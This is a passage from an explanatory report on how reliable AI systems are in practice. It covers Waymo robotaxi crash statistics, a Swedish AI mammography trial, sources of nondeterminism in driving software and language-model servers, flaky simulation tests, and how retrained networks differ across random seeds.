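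The researchers also adjust for location by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If Waymo's cars drive most of their miles downtown, the benchmark mostly reflects the human crash rate downtown.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of automated vehicles under a standing order. It includes crashes regardless of fault, so a Waymo car that another driver hits at a red light counts as a crashed vehicle, just as a human-driven car would. It leaves out legally parked cars and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave them out too.

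Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may be too low, because it counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The count is only about three, so a few missing reports could double it. But six crashes against 58 would still be a reduction of about 90 per cent.

### The IIHS study

Waymo's employees did most of this work on their own company's record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit US research body, published an outside check in July 2026. Car insurers fund all of the institute's work, according to *Driving Automation Research Program*, a presentation by IIHS statistician Eric Teoh (2019).

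Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead removed from the automated total any crash that a person wouldn't have reported. They began with 1,692 reports from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024, which they reduced to 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, and those that weren't real crashes, such as driving over small debris, which left 736 cases.

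Most of these were trivial, because NHTSA's order at the time covered almost any contact. The three researchers therefore read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

The result depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the incidents over about 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so counting all 372 would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high. Counting only the 64 gives 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice, because counting only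 the 25 clear cases would have given a rate of 0.50, or 88 per cent lower than the human rate.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 4 per cent higher.

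San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction there. The table covers all police-reportable crashes while Waymo's figure covers injury crashes, which explains part of the difference. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' rates are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76 per cent. But their human rate is a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two human rates differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, about what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. In San Francisco, most of the gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach better reflects where its cars drive, but it also makes the reduction depend more on Waymo's modelling in San Francisco than in the other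 cities.

The study isn't fully independent, because its mileage data comes from Waymo and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows how misleading those descriptions can be. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, though human readers may do better.

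Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end crashes. For every 100 times someone ran into the back of a driverless car, driverless cars ran into the back of someone else about 12 times, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. This agrees with Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did, although that figure is based on only two crashes.

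These reductions are larger than IIHS once expected. In 2020, its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that more accurate perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third of crashes. To avoid the rest, designers would have to make the cars prioritize safety. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so cautious driving rules probably explain part of its record, along with good perception.

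### Objections to the comparison

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or texting, and people whose cars lack modern safety features. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* objects that a driving system can beat this average without being as good as a sober, attentive driver.

Older human-driven cars explain little of the gap in injury claims between human drivers and Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for the two over about 25 million Waymo miles. Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021.

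Researchers can't run the same check for sober, attentive drivers, because no public data show how many miles they drive. But if sober, attentive drivers were as safe as Waymo's cars, drunk, tired and distracted drivers would have to account for more than four-fifths of the vehicles in injury crashes. That share seems too high, though distraction is hard to measure. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, since one is with how people actually drive and the other is with how well they could drive. Koopman's careful driver, who slows down before a danger appears, is an even higher standard, and crash rates can't show whether Waymo meets it.

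Professional drivers might be the fairest comparison for a taxi service. Waymo says that no public data give these drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail, but a report that circulated in New York in July 2026 concluded that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) replies in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one San Francisco crash makes up a third of the statistical case. A human driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. Counting crashes regardless of fault is reasonable over hundreds of crashes, because other people hit human drivers too, but one such accident can decide the result when there are only a handful.

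Crashes involving driverless cars injure fewer people partly because many of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. In Jang's data on driverless cars from all operators, 28 per cent of the crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. The share was 44 per cent for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that difference. Empty cars have little effect on airbag figures, because a Waymo car's airbags fire whether or not it has passengers. Waymo crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent than the benchmark.

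Waymo's choice of where and when to drive, another point critics raise, seems to make the task harder within its cities. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that people driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average local driver, because robotaxis do more of their driving in dense districts and late at night. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82 per cent lower than that higher benchmark.

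The choice of cities is a more serious limitation. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo has since opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026), but the figures don't yet include those cities. Human crash rates also differ greatly between places. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* puts Atlanta's injury-crash rate on freeways at about three times San Diego's. The 82 per cent reduction on the streets of five cities therefore can't be used to predict results in other operating domains. The cars also achieved this record with help from remote staff, who give them extra information in unusual situations.

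No adjustment to the benchmark can account for harms that involve no crash. A robotaxi can stop in a bike lane or illegally pass a school bus without touching anyone. It can also block an ambulance, and the delay may harm a patient without appearing in the crash statistics. Waymo replies that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle runs into a stopped Waymo, but that covers only part of the harm. Waymo has recalled its software over some of its cars' traffic violations. Human drivers also park in bike lanes, so a full comparison would need rates of such behaviour for them too.

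### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage data for this kind of study to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. These totals include test drives with a human supervisor, and they can't show which company is safest without the miles each one drove. Zoox's 10 crashes would be a far higher rate than human drivers' if its cars had driven 1 million miles, but a lower rate than Waymo's if they had driven 10 million.

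NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. IIHS (2026) sent the agency a letter in April asking it to require monthly mileage for each location. Without those figures, outsiders would have no reliable way to tell if an operator's safety got worse as it expanded.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which researchers can do without mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, at between 23 and 46 per cent of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was between 19 and 56 per cent. The language model that sorted the crashes often got their type wrong, but Jang could check its work on single-vehicle crashes directly, so that result is more reliable. The mix doesn't show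 how often the cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo accounts for 79 per cent of these driverless crashes, so the findings mostly describe its cars.

Tesla's driving software is harder to assess because most people who use it have to supervise it, so crash records reflect the software and the driver together. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that police records don't show whether the automation was switched on, so researchers have to rely on the rates that manufacturers choose to publish. Tesla's cars account for most of the driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's data, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period that the IIHS study covers, and the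 evidence here doesn't show whether the service is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The same is true of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, which run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. NHTSA's order doesn't apply there, so researchers can't use its data to repeat the IIHS study. They would need the companies' crash reports and mileage, along with human crash rates for the same streets.

Waymo's results can't replace the missing results for other systems, because driving systems differ enormously. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision, in simulation and on a test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills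 the researchers tested.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The disputes over Waymo's benchmark arise because nobody assigned trips at random to robotaxis and human drivers. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a group with AI or a group without it, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers in Sweden ran such a trial, called MASAI, within the national breast screening programme.

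*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

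ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the trial's earlier results, screening in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the software made radiologists miss dangerous tumours, this number should rise.

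The rate of interval cancers didn't rise noticeably with AI. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The AI group's rate was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly met that standard. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases, so the trial doesn't establish the 12 per cent reduction reported in the AusDoc headline.

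The evidence of better detection is stronger. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The gain appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the place where they began. Among women without cancer, 98.5 per cent in each group were correctly cleared, so the extra detection didn't bring more false alarms.

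At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how well the software would do alone. The trial also tested only version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A hospital that installs a later version needs separate evidence that the later version performs at least as well.

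## Does the same input always give the same output?

A frozen neural network should always give the same output for the same input, but a car that uses one may still behave differently in the same situation. In *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*, Alcon, Brando and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They found that the network's forward pass has one of the steadier running times, because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which take almost the same time whatever the camera sees. Most of the variation comes from outside the network, for example when programs compete for memory or a message reaches the next module late.

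Whether the same input always gives the same output depends on what counts as input. An engineer who replays a drive usually supplies the recorded sensor data, but the exact time each message arrives can also affect the result. If the recording leaves out those times, the system looks random even though every part of it follows fixed rules.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit kind keeps about 16. Writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 in full takes 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1. The order of the steps then changes the result:

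(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. Most rounding errors are far smaller than this one. In another example from the post, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the program got 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

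A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores that work at the same time. In some operations, each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a language model normally contains no such operations, although engineers have often blamed them for varying outputs. When the company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit.

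### Batch size on language-model servers

Language-model servers can give different answers to the same question, even when they always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up sums in whichever way is fastest for the current batch, so the order of addition depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control.

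To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Each later token depended on the ones before it, so the responses became more different as they went on.

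The fix is to add the numbers in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. With that change, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. The company attributes much of the slowdown to code it had not yet optimised.

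A car's computer has no other users, so if it processes images from the same eight cameras at every step, the batch size is always eight. This removes the main cause of variation on servers. Many driving networks also save time and power by using 8-bit whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order.

Some risk remains in the car, because software that sorts laser points into a grid may use an operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines also warns that a different graphics processor or software version can change the result. When engineers replay a car's recordings in a data centre, on other chips and in large batches, the network's outputs may differ very slightly from those in the car. That difference could reverse a choice that was nearly tied on the road.

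### Late and lost messages

Timing varies much more than the arithmetic. After a network detects the objects in a scene, ordinary code handles them one at a time, so a busy crossing takes longer to process than an empty road. Alcon and colleagues add that processor cores slow each other down when they use the same memory, and that the operating system interrupts programs to do other work.

These delays change the output because Apollo's modules don't wait for one another. Each module takes the latest message available, and a newer message can replace an earlier one before it is read. A short delay can therefore change the information the planner has.

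Alcon and colleagues recorded 35 seconds of a simulated drive and replayed the recording 1,000 times on a desktop computer. Every replay began from the same state, with no other application running.

| Module | Messages processed per replay | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-scan processing | 512 to 535 | 23 to 30 ms |
| Prediction | 539 to 552 | 7 to 8 ms |
| Planning | 511 to 531 | 35 to 61 ms |

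In one replay, the module that finds obstacles in laser scans took unusually long over two scans in a row. Three more scans arrived before it was ready again. It processed only the newest, skipped the other two, and handled the next few scans late. The scanner produced about 15 scans a second, so a car at 40 mph would travel about 1.2 metres between one scan and the next. The averages in the table don't show this problem, because 30 milliseconds is less than half the time between scans.

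Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, found that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, return identical paths for identical inputs. However, rerunning a simulated drive rarely gives the planner identical inputs. In one set of simulations, Apollo planned about 231,000 paths, and a rerun reproduced only about 1,100 of them exactly. When the researchers reconstructed the planner's inputs from recorded messages and fed them to it directly, almost 225,000 paths matched.

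Engineers can also make the modules exchange messages in a fixed order. Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk and Mitigation of Nondeterminism in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that their deterministic system could match or exceed the throughput of ROS 2, which many robots use to pass messages. Even with high throughput, though, a module that must handle messages in a fixed order may have to wait for a late one.

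A delay with no upper limit is more dangerous than a lost scan. *Autonomy Today* (Liu, Wagle and colleagues, 2024) showed that CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics processors, can delay a task indefinitely, so a network can give its answer too late even if it does the same number of multiplications every time. Such delays caused a system failure in a vehicle that WeRide was testing.

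For this reason, designers set a deadline for the whole chain from sensor data to driving command. Toba and Azumi explain in *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time* that a system that misses this deadline must move quickly to a safe state.

### Sensor noise

Even when a car is parked and nothing in the scene moves, each pixel in its camera collects a slightly different number of photons in each image. If a pixel collects 1,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by the square root of 1,000, which is about 32, or 3 per cent.

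That is about half a million times the largest relative error from rounding one 32-bit number. With the coarser 16-bit numbers that many networks use, the noise is still more than ten times the largest rounding error. If a rounding error would change a car's decision, sensor noise probably would too. Rounding therefore matters mainly to engineers who want to repeat a test exactly, and has little effect on how much a car's behaviour varies in traffic.

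### Random choices in generative planners

Some planners are designed to give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a mattress lies in the middle of a lane, and in the training data half the drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. A network that learns to predict the average position will steer straight at the mattress. A generative planner instead learns the range of paths that drivers take and picks one at random, so it should go left or right.

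Variation from random numbers is the easiest kind to control. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An engineer who records the seed can repeat the planner's choices. A lost message can still change those choices, because the planner may skip a draw and then use a different random number at every later step than it did in the original run. Designers can prevent this by setting a new seed from the time stamp of each sensor frame.

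A fixed seed can also hide a fault. If a planner picks a dangerous path in 1 per cent of draws, a test with one seed has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and will then pass every time it is repeated. Engineers would need to try 299 different seeds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous path.

### How a small difference becomes a different manoeuvre

Most small differences disappear. If a rounding error turns the wheel by a thousandth of a degree, the car moves very slightly off its path and the next command steers it back. Small differences are dangerous when the planner is close to a boundary between two decisions.

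Suppose a car approaches a coned-off lane with a van alongside in the next lane. The planner scores merging ahead of the van at 0.50001 and merging behind it at 0.50000. A change of 0.00002 in either score can reverse the choice. In one run the car speeds up by 1 metre per second every second, and in the other it slows down at the same rate. After three seconds, the car's positions in the two runs differ by 9 metres and its speeds by 6 metres per second, or about 13 mph. The cameras now record different scenes, and switching to the other plan could be unsafe.

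Huai and colleagues describe a case in which Apollo behaved differently across runs of the same simulated scene. The car drove around a stationary vehicle and approached another waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the waiting car.

Other road users can also cause runs to diverge. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated a motorway scene in which a simulated car cuts in front of the car under test. In one run, the other car got ahead before changing lanes, and the crash was so severe that the tested car had to stop. In another, the other car changed lanes while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a gentler collision and finished the route. The researchers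 suspect that a slight early difference in the other car's path grew into these two outcomes.

A planner can safely choose different manoeuvres from one run to the next if both manoeuvres are safe. In the Apollo scene, the fault was that the planner could turn left from the wrong lane. If it had made the same choice every time, the fault would have appeared either in every run or in none until the scene changed slightly.

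### Simulated tests that pass and fail

Programmers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, show two runs of a test in which a car follows a bicycle. Both runs start from the same scene, but the car hits the bicycle in only one. Amini and colleagues measured how often this happens in five combinations of driving software and simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) also reports a rate of flaky tests, though they were not its main subject.

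| Source | What was tested | What differed between runs | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | Five combinations of software and simulator | Pass or fail | 1% to 74% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | End-to-end model in the CARLA simulator | Number of safety violations | 44% (96 of 220) |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | Small network in the MetaDrive simulator | Number of safety violations | 0.3% (3 of 1,000) |
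| Huai and colleagues | Apollo scenes that ended in a collision | Collision missing from at least one of nine reruns | 28% (187 of 658) |
| *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* | Self-driving software in simulation | Pass or fail | 1% to 5% |

These rates measure different things. Osikowicz and colleagues count a test as flaky if a car commits one violation in one run and two in the next, even though it fails both times. Huai and colleagues looked only at scenes that had already produced a collision, and such scenes are more likely than most to be close calls.

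Much of the variation also comes from the simulators. CARLA runs on a game engine, software designed for fast graphics rather than exact repetition. Osikowicz and colleagues compared runs step by step and found that repeated runs of all 220 CARLA scenes eventually diverged. In 217 scenes, the first difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, so the simulator was probably not starting each run in quite the same state. The version of CARLA they used also had a known fault in its collision detection. The 44 per cent figure is therefore mainly a warning about simulated tests and doesn't mean that real cars behave differently in 44 per cent of such scenes.

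Amini and colleagues found far more flaky tests with an end-to-end model than with a modular system. They found the fewest among tests that checked only lane keeping. The end-to-end model may react more strongly to small changes in the image, but they compared only one system of each type, so the difference may come from the particular software.

Better settings can solve part of the problem. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2022) proposes a method for finding the conditions under which variation between runs becomes negligible. Osikowicz and colleagues advise engineers to check a simulator by running at least 30 scenes ten times each before relying on it. At five minutes per run, that takes 25 hours.

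Some researchers discard flaky tests, including those who reported the 1 to 5 per cent figure. This keeps a data set tidy, but it's bad practice in safety testing because it can remove the scenes in which the car is closest to a crash. Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result. Depending on the setup, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once.

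To find the cause of a flaky failure, engineers need to know whether the randomness comes from the software under test or from the equipment around it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies one system of each kind. The first makes random choices when it dispatches jobs, so a fixed seed would make it repeatable. The second is a small wheeled robot whose runs vary because of the infrastructure, so a fixed seed would not help.

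### Should engineers require determinism?

The strongest argument for determinism is that it lets engineers check whether a repair worked. The Apollo car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. If a programmer changed the code without fixing the fault, the next run would still pass about 80 per cent of the time, and ten runs in a row would pass about 11 per cent of the time. With a deterministic system, engineers could tell from one run whether the car still crashes in that exact scene.

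Applied Intuition (2023), which sells simulation software, argues that unrepeatable results damage confidence in engineering decisions, and that determinism becomes harder to achieve the longer a team works without it. The company has an interest in saying so, but Huai and colleagues offer some support. Their method of replaying the planner's exact inputs reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions every time, and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44 to 78 per cent.

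If engineers change the planner, a recorded drive is valid only up to the point where the car would take a different path, because its cameras would then record something else. Engineers can replay the drive to check that the old mistake is gone, but they need a closed-loop simulation to find out whether the new path is safe.

Determinism also helps to catch broken hardware. Critical systems often run the same calculation on two processors and compare the answers. If healthy processors always give identical answers, any difference reveals a fault. If their answers can differ slightly, the designers have to choose how much difference to allow, and a fault that changes the answer by less than that can go unnoticed.

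Human drivers are licensed even though they aren't deterministic. A driver may take a gap in traffic one day and leave a similar one the next. Society judges drivers by their results, and crash rates are a way to judge Waymo's cars by theirs. Those rates would be just as valid if the cars made random choices, because they average over everything that happened in millions of miles. A system can therefore be safe without being deterministic. Determinism is still useful where engineers can have it, because it lets them replay a mistake and correct it in every car, which is one of the main advantages software has over people.

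Another objection is that a deterministic system can be wrong every time, like the car that drove through the tape. If a fleet met the same scene 1,000 times, cars that chose randomly and crashed in 10 per cent of runs would have about 100 crashes. Deterministic cars would have either none or 1,000, if nobody intervened. A deterministic design that fails in one scene out of ten has the same overall crash rate as the random one, but its failures are concentrated in particular scenes. This makes them easier to find in testing and more damaging if testing misses them.

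Randomness is sometimes useful. Two identical cars that meet in a narrow street could both back up to let the other pass, then both move forward, and keep repeating this indefinitely. A random delay would break the pattern, but so would a fixed rule that gives priority to the car with the lower serial number.

Alcon and colleagues raise a more serious conflict, between giving consistent outputs and accounting for uncertainty. Apollo's networks give a probability for each type of object, but the software uses only the most probable type. An object that is 51 per cent likely to be a plastic bag and 49 per cent likely to be a child is always treated as a plastic bag. The researchers consider it essential for safety that a system take this uncertainty into account, even though some ways of doing so make its behaviour more variable. These include choosing the type at random according to the probabilities,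 and randomly varying the network's parameters to see how much its answers differ.

Engineers rarely have to give up determinism to make a system cautious, because a system can detect uncertainty without choosing randomly. It can slow down whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities is small. It can also run five fixed networks and compare their answers, which takes more computing but gives the same result every time.

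Exact repetition makes the most sense in the laboratory, where a simulation can pause until every message has arrived. On the road, a planner that waits for a late message may brake too late, so using the newest data is often safer than keeping to a fixed order. It is reasonable to require that engineers can reconstruct any decision made on the road afterwards. For that, the car has to record which messages each module used and when, along with the sensor data, any random seeds, the system's internal state and the exact software version.

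Engineers should also vary each scene slightly, by moving the cones a few centimetres, adding camera noise or delaying a message by 20 milliseconds, and count how often the car does something dangerous. It is probably fine if the car merges at 60 metres in some runs and at 58 in others, but a car that sometimes hits the cones needs to be fixed, even if it passes the original test every time.

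## Does a retrained or updated model behave the same way?

Developers of driving systems keep replacing their frozen networks with new ones. A new version can behave differently from the old one even if both learned from the same data. The two usually score about the same in tests and differ mainly in cases the tests left out, so an update can introduce a fault that reaches the road before anyone notices it.

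### Why two trainings on the same data differ

Training starts from random parameters. If every unit in a layer began with identical values, each would produce the same output and receive the same correction, so the layer could do no more than a single unit. Random values prevent this, but they also mean that each training run starts from different values and can produce a different network.

The order of the examples matters too. A training program usually shuffles the data and corrects the parameters after each small batch, so every correction depends on the earlier ones. Imagine a network with one parameter, which starts at 0, and two examples, which fit best when the parameter is 1 and 3. Each correction moves the parameter halfway towards the current example's best value:

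1 first, then 3: 0 → 0.5 → 1.75

3 first, then 1: 0 → 1.5 → 1.25

With more passes and smaller corrections, both orders would end up near 2. But training a network with millions of parameters can end at many different sets of parameter values.

Engineers can use a random seed to fix a model's starting values and the order of its training examples, but the hardware may still add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even a tiny rounding difference during training alters every later correction to the model.

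If engineers also force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, they can reproduce a network exactly. This helps in an investigation but not much with updates. Developers usually retrain because they have new data or a new design, and either one changes the course of training.

### Underspecification

Suppose a very simple cone detector gives each object a score:

score = a × colour + b × shape

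Suppose a car's cone detector scores each object as a × colour + b × shape, where colour is 1 for an orange object and 0 otherwise, and shape is 1 for a cone-shaped object and 0 otherwise. The car treats anything that scores above 0.5 as a cone. In the training data, every cone is orange and cone-shaped, and no other object is either. Any a and b that add up to 1 therefore fit the data perfectly. One training run might end with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and another with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Both detectors classify every object correctly on a test drawn from the same data. But if a cone has faded to grey, the first detector gives it 0.1 and misses it, while the second gives it 0.9 and detects it.

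D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on examples held out from training. Earlier researchers had noticed that one task can have many good solutions, and this study, led by Google researchers, measured the consequences in practical systems.

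The study distinguishes underspecification from cases where every network learns the wrong pattern because of flaws in the data. One skin-cancer classifier, for instance, relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining on the same images wouldn't fix that, because the ink predicted cancer in them. With underspecification, the wrong pattern fits the data no better than the right one, and the random seed can determine which one a network learns.

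D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random starting values. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger set of images. They tested every version on ordinary photographs and on heavily degraded copies. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between versions, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
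|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |

For ResNet-50, scores on pixelated images had 24 times the spread of scores on ordinary ones. A developer couldn't have picked out the more robust networks in advance, because networks that scored well on ordinary photographs didn't reliably score well on degraded ones. Still, a spread of 2.4 points is a much smaller problem than the fall from 76 to 20 per cent, which retraining did nothing to prevent.

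The disagreement on individual images is probably more worrying for a safety engineer. On average, two ResNet-50 versions with almost identical accuracy gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs. If a developer replaced one with the other, the answers for up to 8 per cent of all the photographs could change from right to wrong, and as many from wrong to right, without changing the average score. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the versions disagreed on 51 per cent of images. BiT versions disagreed less, on 6 per cent of ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of ObjectNet images.

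The study found the same pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten versions of the system differed more from one another on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly for the fifth. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but chance is unlikely to explain the result (p = 0.007). A clinic that bought such a camera might therefore get good or bad results depending on a random number used in the developer's training run.

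Later research suggests that the variation in average accuracy is less serious than it looked. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) summarises two follow-ups. Picard (2021) trained ResNet-50 with 50 seeds and found that the best and worst differed in accuracy by half a percentage point. Jordan (2023) found that seeds with higher scores on one test set did no better on average on a second, so much of the difference between seeds is apparently due to chance in which images the test set contains.

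### Certified robustness across random seeds

Le and Cao looked at certified robustness, a property that accuracy doesn't capture. It is the share of images for which a program called a verifier can prove that no pixel change below a chosen size will alter the network's answer.

The researchers trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set, and ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed. The researchers then gave the verifier up to five minutes for each of 100 test images per network, at several sizes of change.

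| Data set | Largest change to a pixel | Average share certified | Spread between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The best and worst digit networks were as much as 83 points apart. Their accuracy, by contrast, had a spread of only 0.057 points.

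The study's design partly explains that contrast. Le and Cao stopped each training run once the network reached a set accuracy, 99.4 per cent for digits and 84 per cent for frost, so the accuracies were bound to be close. The certified share also falls steeply, from 82 to 22 per cent as the permitted change grows from 0.006 to 0.008. That is about 30 points per 0.001, so a spread of 29 points could come from networks that differ by only about a seventh in how much change they tolerate. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only ten small networks per data set.

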